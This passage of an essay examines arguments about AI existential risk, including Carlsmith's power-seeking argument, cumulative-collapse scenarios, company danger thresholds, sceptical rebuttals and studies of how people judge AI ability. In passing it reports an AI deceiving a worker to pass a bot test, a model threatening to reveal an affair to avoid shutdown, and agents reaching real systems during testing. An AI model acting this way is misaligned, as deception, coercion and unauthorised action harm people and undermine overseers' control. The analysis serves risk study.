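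A narrow system can also supply the one skill that a dangerous person lacks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research by the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals into whether machine-learning tools for drug discovery could help create poisons resembling the nerve agent VX. A program that proposes molecules is as narrow as a chess program. It can't make the poison or choose the victims, but a malicious chemist could do both without its help.

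Müller and Cannon concede that badly designed or misused instrumental AI could do great damage, and they call it the main problem we face and perhaps a catastrophic risk. They add that controlling AI would in that case be a very different problem, but they don't say how. One difference is that the police can look for a person who misuses a tool. However, instrumental AI can be broad, so their concession doesn't establish how much damage a narrow system could do. The drug-discovery example is better evidence of that.

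People sometimes argue that a superintelligence would wipe us out because more intelligent species tend to wipe out less intelligent ones. Richards and colleagues reply that in the Late Devonian, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is a good reply to the claim that superior intelligence is what causes extinctions, but it is less comforting than they intend, because it also means that something unintelligent can be dangerous.

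### A collapse with many causes

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, thinks that lesser harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, by which she means human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. She contrasts this "accumulative" hypothesis with the usual "decisive" one, in which a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken economies, governments and public trust over the years, until a shock that the world could otherwise have survived causes a collapse.

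She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. If a power station fails, other stations take on its load, and some can fail under the strain. Each failure makes the next more likely, and beyond some threshold the whole grid goes down. She expects similar chains among AI systems, for instance when one program's mistakes become another program's data.

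Her illustration, set in 2040, describes a series of crises that none of its AI systems could have caused alone. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of fake news have left them too suspicious of one another to cooperate on repairs. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

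Kasirzadeh says that her argument applies both to general systems and to narrower ones with extreme abilities in particular domains. The mechanism she describes does apply to both, but her 2040 scenario involves a good deal of general ability. In it, AI maintains and improves itself, does creative work and takes over most of the new jobs that people had hoped for. This requires many machines that can together do a great deal, though no single machine has to do everything.

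She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can spread everywhere. But the pandemic is a mixed example, because most economies and supply chains recovered. She explains in detail how civilisation would collapse but says little about why the survivors could never rebuild, so her scenario describes a catastrophe but not an existential one.

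Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and that regulators could watch for warning signs as they already do in banking. She does not say where the critical thresholds lie, but proposes computer simulations to study them. Her hypothesis is therefore a reason to monitor how the harms interact, but it does not yet include a way to estimate how likely a collapse is.

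### Permanent loss of human control

Even a complete collapse would leave nobody in charge, which is different from machines being in charge. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a careful argument for the second possibility. He avoids relying on the word "intelligence" and describes a system with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
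- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to show, fairly accurately, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

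1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
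5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith says that advanced capability does not require AGI or superintelligence, and that a group of smaller systems working together could have it. He dislikes the contrast between "narrow AI" and "AGI" because it confuses a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them.

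Carlsmith's three properties help answer Müller and Cannon's question of how a game-playing program could ever become a threat to the world. AlphaGo is a planner by his definitions, since it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. But its model covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness, and skill at Go brings hardly any power. A better Go program would be no closer to having either. Someone would have to build a system that also models people, money and electricity.

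That requirement restores some of the breadth that Carlsmith seemed to have dropped. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. To do that, it would have to know something about engineers, companies, laws and the police. Its understanding of the world could not be narrow, though it might be bad at poetry or folding laundry and outperform people at only a few tasks.

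Paraphrases of the argument can lose this distinction. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) puts its own wording beside Carlsmith's and describes the first property as the ability to do "many important tasks at or above human level". A useful office assistant might meet that description. Carlsmith's wording requires better-than-human performance at tasks that bring power, and there may be few of these.

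Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that seek power because he finds it hard to see how other systems could cause damage that people never contain. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up. A capable system that needed power for its objectives would work against the people trying to stop it.

He gives the first premise a probability of 65%, the second 80% and the third 40%, which together come to about 21%. His overall estimate in 2021 was roughly 5%, which implies a probability of about 25% for the other three premises combined. A year later he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers, partly because most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. The numbers are more useful for identifying where people disagree. For example, someone who thinks companies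 will mostly use specialised programs that don't plan should lower the second number but can keep the others.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the assumption that a machine more intelligent than a person would be more powerful than people. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he lives in a society that has accumulated knowledge and tools. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to match the achievements of a society.

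This weakens arguments about "intelligence" more than it weakens Carlsmith's, because he names the tasks and considers the systems collectively. Grace also guesses that AI would be better than people at learning what humanity knows and at coordinating. But she is right that power depends on things a clever machine might lack, such as money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust.

Grace also points out that a system would need long-term goals. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend time raising funds for better chess training. Similarly, a machine whose goals extend only to next week has little reason to take over the world. Grace doubts that customers will pay for machines that plan a century ahead. But they may well pay for machines that plan a few years ahead, and nobody knows how far ahead a machine must plan to be dangerous.

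Richards and colleagues think a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve us because it would need people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations. That is an argument against extinction, but people could survive and still lose control, just as a farmer keeps his cows alive because he needs them while controlling how they live.

### Thresholds for particular abilities

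AI companies that test their models for dangerous abilities now largely test by domain, and they add safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. This means Astra, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

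Hacking is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power. But Astra could fit OpenAI's description without beating the best human hackers or having any objectives. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI designed its extra safety work to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. A criminal could misuse the model for its hacking skill alone, but to take unauthorised actions itself, the model would also need some tendency to act against its owners' wishes.

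The second worry is no longer only theoretical. In 2026, AI agents reached real systems while being tested. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face as one reason for strengthening safeguards.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, a model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon.

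In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it later put Claude Sonnet 5.5 under the same protections. It also judged that the more capable Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, points out that this judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations.

These findings are more informative than a statement that a model is or isn't dangerous, because each one specifies an ability, a kind of user and a kind of harm. They also show that a model can reach one danger threshold without reaching another. However, "treated as having" describes a decision about safeguards and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has watched a novice make a weapon with the model's help. The companies also choose the thresholds and run many of the tests themselves, and announcing that a product is dangerously good at hacking partly serves to advertise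 it.

A threshold in one domain does not show that a narrow system could cross it. The claims about Astra and Claude are narrow, but both are general-purpose models, and breaking into an unfamiliar network probably draws on reading and planning as well as knowledge of code.

### The reverse slide in two sceptical arguments

Sceptics can also move too quickly from present systems to a general conclusion. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argues that AI firms are not close to building anything that could threaten humanity, so governments should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It accepts, however, that nobody has solved the problem of getting a superintelligence to do what its developers intend, and says that people must eventually face it.

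Brookings offers the reassurance that because today's systems are narrow, the harm they do is confined to particular domains and "limited in scope". This assumes that harm in one domain stays small. That assumption fails for cybersecurity, since hospitals, banks and power grids all depend on software. Also, while the boat-racing program Brookings cites is narrow, two of its other examples involve systems that can do a wide range of tasks. GPT-4 got past a test meant to keep out bots by hiring a human online and pretending to have poor eyesight, and an Anthropic model sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair if he shut it down.

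Brookings' conclusion that there is "plenty of time" also assumes that the weaknesses of AI in 2025 would last for many years. As evidence, it said that improvements seemed to have slowed and that the latest gains were mostly in science, mathematics, logic and coding. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. They may have been right, but the question was only about scaling. Developers have since changed their training methods as well as adding computing power, so the survey is weak evidence of how soon general intelligence might arrive.

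Brookings claimed there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By August 2026, on Anthropic's own ratings, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, but Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Brookings was wrong about how quickly agents would reach the technician's level, though no model can yet do the work without supervision.

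In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) breaks the argument that AI could cause human extinction into an intelligence explosion, a superintelligence and a fatal misalignment of its goals, and compares each with the record from 2023 to 2025. He finds no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no misalignment that engineers could not correct. He also finds that people, not models, invented every important new design. He concludes that the danger is speculative and that attention to it distracts the public from job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies.

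He calls current models "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". They are statistically trained, but chatbots in 2025 were already not narrow in the usual sense of the word. The phrase combines how engineers built the models with what they can do, which makes it sound as though a statistically trained system must have a small range of abilities.

El Louadi states his linking premise more openly than Brookings does. He argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical that one is near. It should make us only slightly more sceptical, because Good expected the explosion to begin once machines could design better machines, and no machine could do that unaided in 2025. Suppose you gave Good's theory a 20% chance of being true. If it were true, you thought there was a 90% chance of seeing no explosion by now, and if it were false, you were certain to see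 none. By Bayes' rule, your 20% should fall to about 18%.

Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But nobody can score above 100%, so gains on any such exam must shrink as models approach full marks. METR's recent finding that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before also counts against his claim that progress showed no acceleration. His strictest claim holds, because people still direct the research and nobody has observed a model improving itself indefinitely on its own.

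El Louadi's claim about strategic awareness was doubtful when he made it. A model that threatens to reveal an affair to avoid being switched off has some idea of what gives it power over a person, even if only in a test. El Louadi points instead to models flattering their users, which he takes as the opposite of coldly pursuing power, but the same model can do both.

El Louadi separates observable risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's account of collapse begins with almost the same observable risks. If she is right, those harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, and following El Louadi's advice to deal with them would also reduce the risk he calls a distraction.

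A sceptic can avoid the reverse slide by explaining why present limits bear on the future. Richards and colleagues do so by arguing that automating all the work that machines need people for would take a long time, and that each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. This is a linking premise, and the claim about time is plausible. It is doubtful that people would intervene, because each step towards automation would look like ordinary business and make money for somebody. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold was a checkpoint of this kind. The company noticed when Astra reached it, added safeguards, restricted the most dangerous functions and released the model.

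## Whether non-specialists are misled more easily

Whether anyone intervenes at such a checkpoint depends partly on voters, legislators and judges, few of whom have trained a model. Specialists often think these people already misunderstand AI. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that popular stories about AI distract the public from understanding what the technology can currently do. One said that Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books contain "wonderful stories" that make AGI easy to talk about but don't show that it is the greatest risk.

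The view that non-specialists are misled more easily has to be broken into smaller claims before it can be tested. People without training might expect a machine that does one thing well to do other things well, as they would expect of a person. They might expect more of a program when someone calls it "AI", or treat all AI systems as if they were one. They might also be too quick to believe arguments about extinction. Researchers have run experiments on each of these claims. But even if non-specialists make all of these mistakes, they are more easily misled than specialists only if specialists make them less often.

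### From one right answer to the next

In people, one impressive ability is fair evidence of others. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, because she needed arithmetic to learn the physics. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on quite different ones. A listener who hears that a machine has passed a physics exam and assumes it can add up a bill is applying a rule that works well for people. The rule fails only if the machine's abilities aren't related in the same way.

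Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how far people follow this rule. They asked online participants to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law, literature and logic puzzles. They did not name the model, so participants could not rely on its reputation.

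When the researchers paired questions at random, most estimates did not change. To find pairs that changed people's estimates, they had to train a program to predict them. The program predicted, for example, that a wrong answer about chemistry would lower people's expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations about basic arithmetic. Wrong answers also have more effect than right ones. For random pairs, the program predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

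When people judge whether a model that answered one question can answer another, they seem to ask whether the two need similar knowledge. This counts against the idea that they infer general ability from any success. Their approach is sensible, but it can still mislead them. Participants who saw a model correctly answer a question about household saving became more confident that it could do a short sum with negative numbers, but Meta's Llama-2 got the first right and the second wrong.

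Vafa and colleagues then compared the expectations their program predicted with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each judgement by the formula

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the chance that people give it of being right, and α is how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. The scores were averaged and divided by the highest possible total. Of the models tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when α was 1 and worst when α was 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model. At 99, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392.

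Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. The effect is small, however. When α is 99, the score consists almost entirely of people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. The two figures therefore mean that, on the questions each model got wrong, people would have given GPT-4 about a 63% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%. GPT-4 also made fewer mistakes.

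### Expecting a machine to be good at everything

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with longer exposure, found more of the habit that critics worry about. In it, 203 American online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another player, either a person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then learned the true scores.

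On average, participants who never learned the scores thought that the AI had beaten them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. Feedback narrowed this gap, but after all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 of a question above equally accurate humans.

Participants who thought the AI was good at one topic also tended to think it was good at the others, much more so than with a human player, and this continued after they had seen the scores. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Participants did notice some differences between topics, but they underestimated how large the differences were.

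Expecting the AI to have a consistent level of ability across topics may have been less foolish than the study's design makes it look. Kelly and colleagues chose language models separately for each topic so that the AI's accuracy would match the human players'. The expectation was therefore wrong for the mix of models in the study, but it might have been right for any one of them. Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so it is reasonable to expect a model that knows a lot of history to know a lot of geography. It would be much less reasonable to expect a chess program's skill to extend to other subjects.

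### Hard for people, hard for machines

A victory at chess impresses people partly because they find chess difficult. Mitchell's list of fallacies includes judging how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for humans. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people do this, using 414 school mathematics problems. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, while people averaged 67%. How difficult a problem was for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT got it right, and ChatGPT did worse than people on the problems they found easy.

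Dreyfuss and Raux then paid participants for accurate predictions. Of these participants, 911 predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest problems correctly and 65% for the hardest. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, their estimates fell by about a third of a point for ChatGPT and two-thirds of a point for a person. They therefore relied on human difficulty less when judging ChatGPT, but they still relied on it even though it did not predict ChatGPT's accuracy.

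In the next stage, participants saw one of ChatGPT's answers and revised their estimate for a different problem. A success on a hard problem raised their estimates more than a success on an easy one. The slope that Dreyfuss and Raux report implies a difference of about 13 percentage points between the effects of the hardest and easiest successes.

Both problems were mathematical, so this evidence is only loosely related to how people move from narrow AI results to claims about superintelligence. It does suggest why a famous victory sounds like such strong evidence. If the order of difficulty were the same for machines as for people, a machine that could beat the world champion at Go could also do everything people find easier, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

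A further experiment tested whether people could learn better from experience. Participants repeatedly assigned problems to a human or an AI and saw whether the answer was right. Humans solved 78% of one set of problems and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best plan was to use humans for the first set and the AI for the second. After 60 rounds, participants chose a final plan.

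For 59 participants, the AI had a name, typed out its answers and appeared in sentences that described it as doing things. The other 58 saw a neutral "black box". In the first group, 34% gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% in the second, and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73%. These results give some support to McDermott's advice to use neutral names. But the groups were small, and because the experiment changed several things at once, the name may have mattered less than the typing.

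### What the label "AI" does

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of a system's name by not describing what the system did. Each of 397 participants, most of them British, rated one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence".

Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than an "algorithm", "machine learning" or a "sophisticated statistical model", and as more humanlike than most of the other terms. They also rated a "computer program" as fairly high in competence, but less humanlike than AI. The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in ratings of competence and 14% of the variation in ratings of human likeness.

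The effect disappeared when participants compared the system with a human on 13 specific tasks. No term produced significantly higher or lower ratings than "artificial intelligence", and the largest difference was 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings varied much more by task. On a scale where 3 means as good as a human, participants rated AI at about 3.7 for identifying faces and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness, so they did not assume that a machine able to recognise faces can do everything.

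Langer and colleagues caution that comparing the systems with a human may have hidden the label's effect by encouraging participants to think of every system as "not a human". But the result also suggests that asking "better than a person at what?" may be enough to stop people relying on the label.

In a second experiment, 622 people read a story in which a system or a human manager either assigned maintenance work to an employee or evaluated his performance. Those who read about a system trusted it less overall when it was labeled "artificial intelligence" than when it was labeled an "algorithm". So the label can raise expectations of a system's ability and lower trust in it. Both effects might make a warning about AI more persuasive, but Langer and colleagues did not test warnings. They also ran the experiments before ChatGPT made AI an everyday product.

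### Blaming one system for another's mistakes

If people treat "AI" as a single thing, we would expect them to hold one system's failures against other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found this pattern in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. The experiments concerned American public services. In one real failure of this kind, Michigan's automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud.

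Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had made a mistake, then judged whether a different algorithm or official would fail too. They generalised more from the algorithm's mistake than from the person's. Longoni and colleagues explain this by saying that people tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as alike. When 300 people rated how much various agents belonged to their own group, on a scale from 1 to 7, humans averaged 5.34 and algorithms 1.86.

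The agencies' systems came from different suppliers or from their own staff, so they probably had little in common. The same inference would be more reasonable today for two chatbots that run on the same model, because they may well share a fault.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pessimism about a single system. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were odder than others. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, more oddly, a discussion of baby food. Participants who saw the odder mistakes lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them later chose a link to it over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, and a strange mistake was a poor guide to how often it would go wrong.

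Overgeneralising from narrow AI results can make people less afraid of powerful AI as well as more afraid. People may expect too much of machines after reading about a victory at a difficult game, or too little after watching a chatbot make a silly mistake. Expecting too little leads them to treat the failures of narrow systems as evidence against claims about superintelligence.

### How far warnings change people's minds

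*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* summarizes earlier polls in which Americans consistently report more concern than excitement about AI, though many choose "equally concerned and excited" when pollsters offer it. These results leave open how much a warning about extinction would change people's attitudes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI causing a catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The catastrophe items raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, which was no longer statistically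 significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

Participants still worried more about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophe. The catastrophe items did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction. In the third, the ratings rose by 0.11 points.

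In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing *immediate* harm, by 0.18 points out of five. Some of them may not have distinguished future systems from present ones. However, the effect was weaker in the third experiment and was no longer statistically significant after correction.

These shifts are too small to suggest that a few headlines make the public panic. They also don't show that anyone was misled. A report that leading scientists fear a catastrophe is some evidence that one is possible, so a reader who becomes slightly more worried may be responding sensibly.

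*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. This is only indirect evidence about belief, because people can believe a message without being mobilised by it.

The same paper suggests that people resist the subject partly because they dislike thinking about death and partly because they underestimate exponential growth. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same absolute increase every four months will predict only fourfold growth. This mistake would make non-specialists too relaxed about AI if the trend continued.

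Testing how arguments, rather than headlines, affect non-specialists has proved difficult. AI Impacts, a research group, compiled *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The first argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to gain power, so that AI will control the future. This argument does not start from a result in a game or an exam, so a reader who found it convincing would not have moved from a narrow result to a claim about superintelligence.

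AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of showing arguments about AI risk to members of the American public. It calls the poll "small and scrappy" and the results "very confusing". A commenter on the AI Impacts blog was struck that adding counterarguments reversed the effect on people's opinions, and suggested following each counterargument with a reply to see whether opinions would reverse again. If they did, people would be responding more to which side came last than to the content of the arguments. That would be a real weakness, but sceptics could exploit it as easily as campaigners.

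### Whether specialists do better

Technical knowledge gives specialists a clear advantage. An engineer who knows that DeepMind trained separate networks for chess and Go is less likely to imagine a single versatile player. But McDermott thought that researchers who gave their programs hopeful names misled themselves first, and specialists' public record is poor. Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and he was badly wrong. Researchers at Microsoft presented a test of diagnosis as a step towards "medical superintelligence".

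Expertise in the task doesn't prevent the mistake either. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task. They also cite one in which radiologists who had good AI predictions didn't diagnose more accurately, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

Langer and colleagues also found that participants with a greater affinity for technology were less inclined to see systems as humanlike, but thought them more competent and rated them more highly in comparison with people. Affinity for technology isn't expertise, but this finding is a reason not to assume that people who are comfortable with technology will be more sceptical of claims about it.

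"Specialist" also covers people who know very different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts, many of whom were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to basic concepts in AI safety. Those who knew least about safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make experts worry, or worried experts may seek out the arguments. Either way, a researcher can be excellent at training models and still know little more than a layperson about whether people could control a much more capable one.

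In the evidence so far, non-specialists overgeneralise in some settings and make careful distinctions in others. This doesn't establish that they do worse than specialists, which would require giving both groups the same test.

### How to test for the slide

None of these experiments measures whether readers notice when "intelligent" changes meaning in an argument about AI risk. Vafa and colleagues come closest by studying how people generalise, and Langer and colleagues by studying how people react to words. A test of this would have to combine the two and vary the wording of an argument while keeping the facts the same.

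Researchers have already written text suitable for testing this, but for other purposes. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, 400 online workers read a text that describes AI beating chess grandmasters and *Jeopardy!* champions, then driverless cars and medical diagnosis, and finally people's worries about the technology. They all read the same text, so the study cannot show how reading about the victories affected their answers.

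An experiment on the slide could randomly assign readers to one of four versions:

- **Ambiguous:** a program is more intelligent than any human at chess, and people cannot control what is more intelligent than they are.
- **Explicit:** a program is better than any human at chess, and people cannot control what is better than they are at nearly everything.
- **Linked:** the explicit version, plus a stated reason to think that the methods behind the chess program will lead to much broader systems.
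- **Warning only:** the claim about control, with no mention of chess.

Everyone would then estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI, and explain in their own words what the chess result has to do with it. If the change of meaning persuades readers, the ambiguous version should raise estimates more than the explicit one. If both raise them equally, the critics are wrong about the cause, and readers may be reacting to an impressive fact about AI.

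Non-specialists are misled more easily if ambiguous wording raises their acceptance of the conclusion by more than it raises specialists' acceptance. Suppose that 45% of non-specialists accept the conclusion after the explicit version and 60% after the ambiguous one, while the figures for specialists are 35% and 40%. The ambiguity then raises acceptance by 15 percentage points among non-specialists and 5 among specialists, so the non-specialists' extra vulnerability is 10 points. Comparing only the 60% with the 40% would exaggerate it, because the two groups also disagree when the wording is clear.

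Such an experiment would be expensive because it needs many readers. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% between two versions with 80% probability takes about 300 readers per version. Detecting a rise that is ten points larger in one group than in the other takes about 600 readers per version in each group, so researchers would have to recruit about 1,200 AI specialists for the ambiguous and explicit versions alone.

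The written explanations would matter as much as the estimates. A specialist might accept the ambiguous version because she relies on an unstated premise about how training methods spread from one task to others. If she can defend that premise, she passes Stoneham's test and the researchers should not count her as misled. The same applies to a non-specialist who offers that premise in plainer words. The researchers should also include some sceptical passages, such as one reporting that a chatbot miscounted the letters in "strawberry" and concluding that AI will never threaten anybody, because readers who object only to the frightening passages may just be rejecting conclusions they dislike.

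## How to separate the two claims when judging a risk argument

Readers can check their own reasoning without waiting for such an experiment. Someone who meets an argument about AI in a newspaper can take it apart with a pencil, in five steps, without knowing how a neural network works:

1. Replace "AI" with the system the speaker means, and "intelligent" with what that system can do.
2. Mark each use of those words, so that a change of meaning between one sentence and the next is easy to see.
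3. Write out the premise that would connect the result to the conclusion.
4. Ask what evidence there is for that premise.
5. List the abilities that the predicted harm requires, and check whether the evidence is about those abilities.

The steps apply equally to an argument that AI is harmless.

### Replacing the disputed words

*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) takes the replacement step from a party game in which a player must get a partner to guess "baseball" without saying "bat", "hit" or "pitch". In its main example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. If neither may use the word "sound", Albert has to talk about vibrations in the air and Barry about the experience of hearing, and they find they have nothing to argue about.

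Forbidding a word can also expose a disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of any group of futurists would predict artificial intelligence within thirty years and congratulate one another on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using "artificial intelligence" or words like "computers" and "think", they might turn out to expect very different things.

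The philosopher David Chalmers describes a similar procedure, the method of elimination, in *Verbal Disputes*. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a claim from their original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about facts, and if they can't, it was probably only about the word.

Two people who disagree about whether AGI has already arrived could drop the term and ask whether a current model can learn an unfamiliar job from its manual. If they agree about that and everything else the model can do, they disagree only about how to use the term. If one says it can learn the job and the other says it can't, they have a factual dispute that a test could settle.

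Chalmers notes that the method also helps clarify what a single speaker is claiming, so it suits someone reading a newspaper article who can't question the writer. Where people disagree about what something is, he gives each meaning its own subscript, like the *c* and *g* in the chess argument. Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one, and a subscript can become such a replacement. A reader can avoid this by writing down what each subscript stands for.

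A speaker who can't restate a claim without the word "intelligence" may still have a meaningful claim. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". If that word were barred, its speakers could still have real moral disagreements but couldn't express them. "Intelligence" is probably not so basic, since MIRI restated its argument without the phrase "general intelligence", but a speaker may need several attempts to rephrase a claim.

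Sometimes the choice of word matters in itself. Chalmers points out that whether an act counts as "murder" can have serious consequences even when everyone agrees about what happened. Similarly, if a law imposed duties on any company that built AGI, the company and the regulator might agree on everything the machine could do and still have good reason to go to court over whether it was AGI.

### Scoring breadth apart from depth

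Replacing the word "intelligent" with a description of what a system can do may produce a very long list. Two published schemes make such lists easier to use by recording how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, put systems on a grid. One column is for narrow systems and the other for general ones, and the rows are levels of performance. Level 0 is for software without AI, such as a calculator. The other levels, which Montreal AI Ethics Institute also lists, are:

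- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least as good as the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Above the Emerging level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent in English. For a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, with Deep Blue and AlphaGo on the fourth level of the narrow column and "not yet achieved" in the general box beside them. Someone who describes AlphaGo this way can fully credit its skill at Go without implying that it can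 do anything else.

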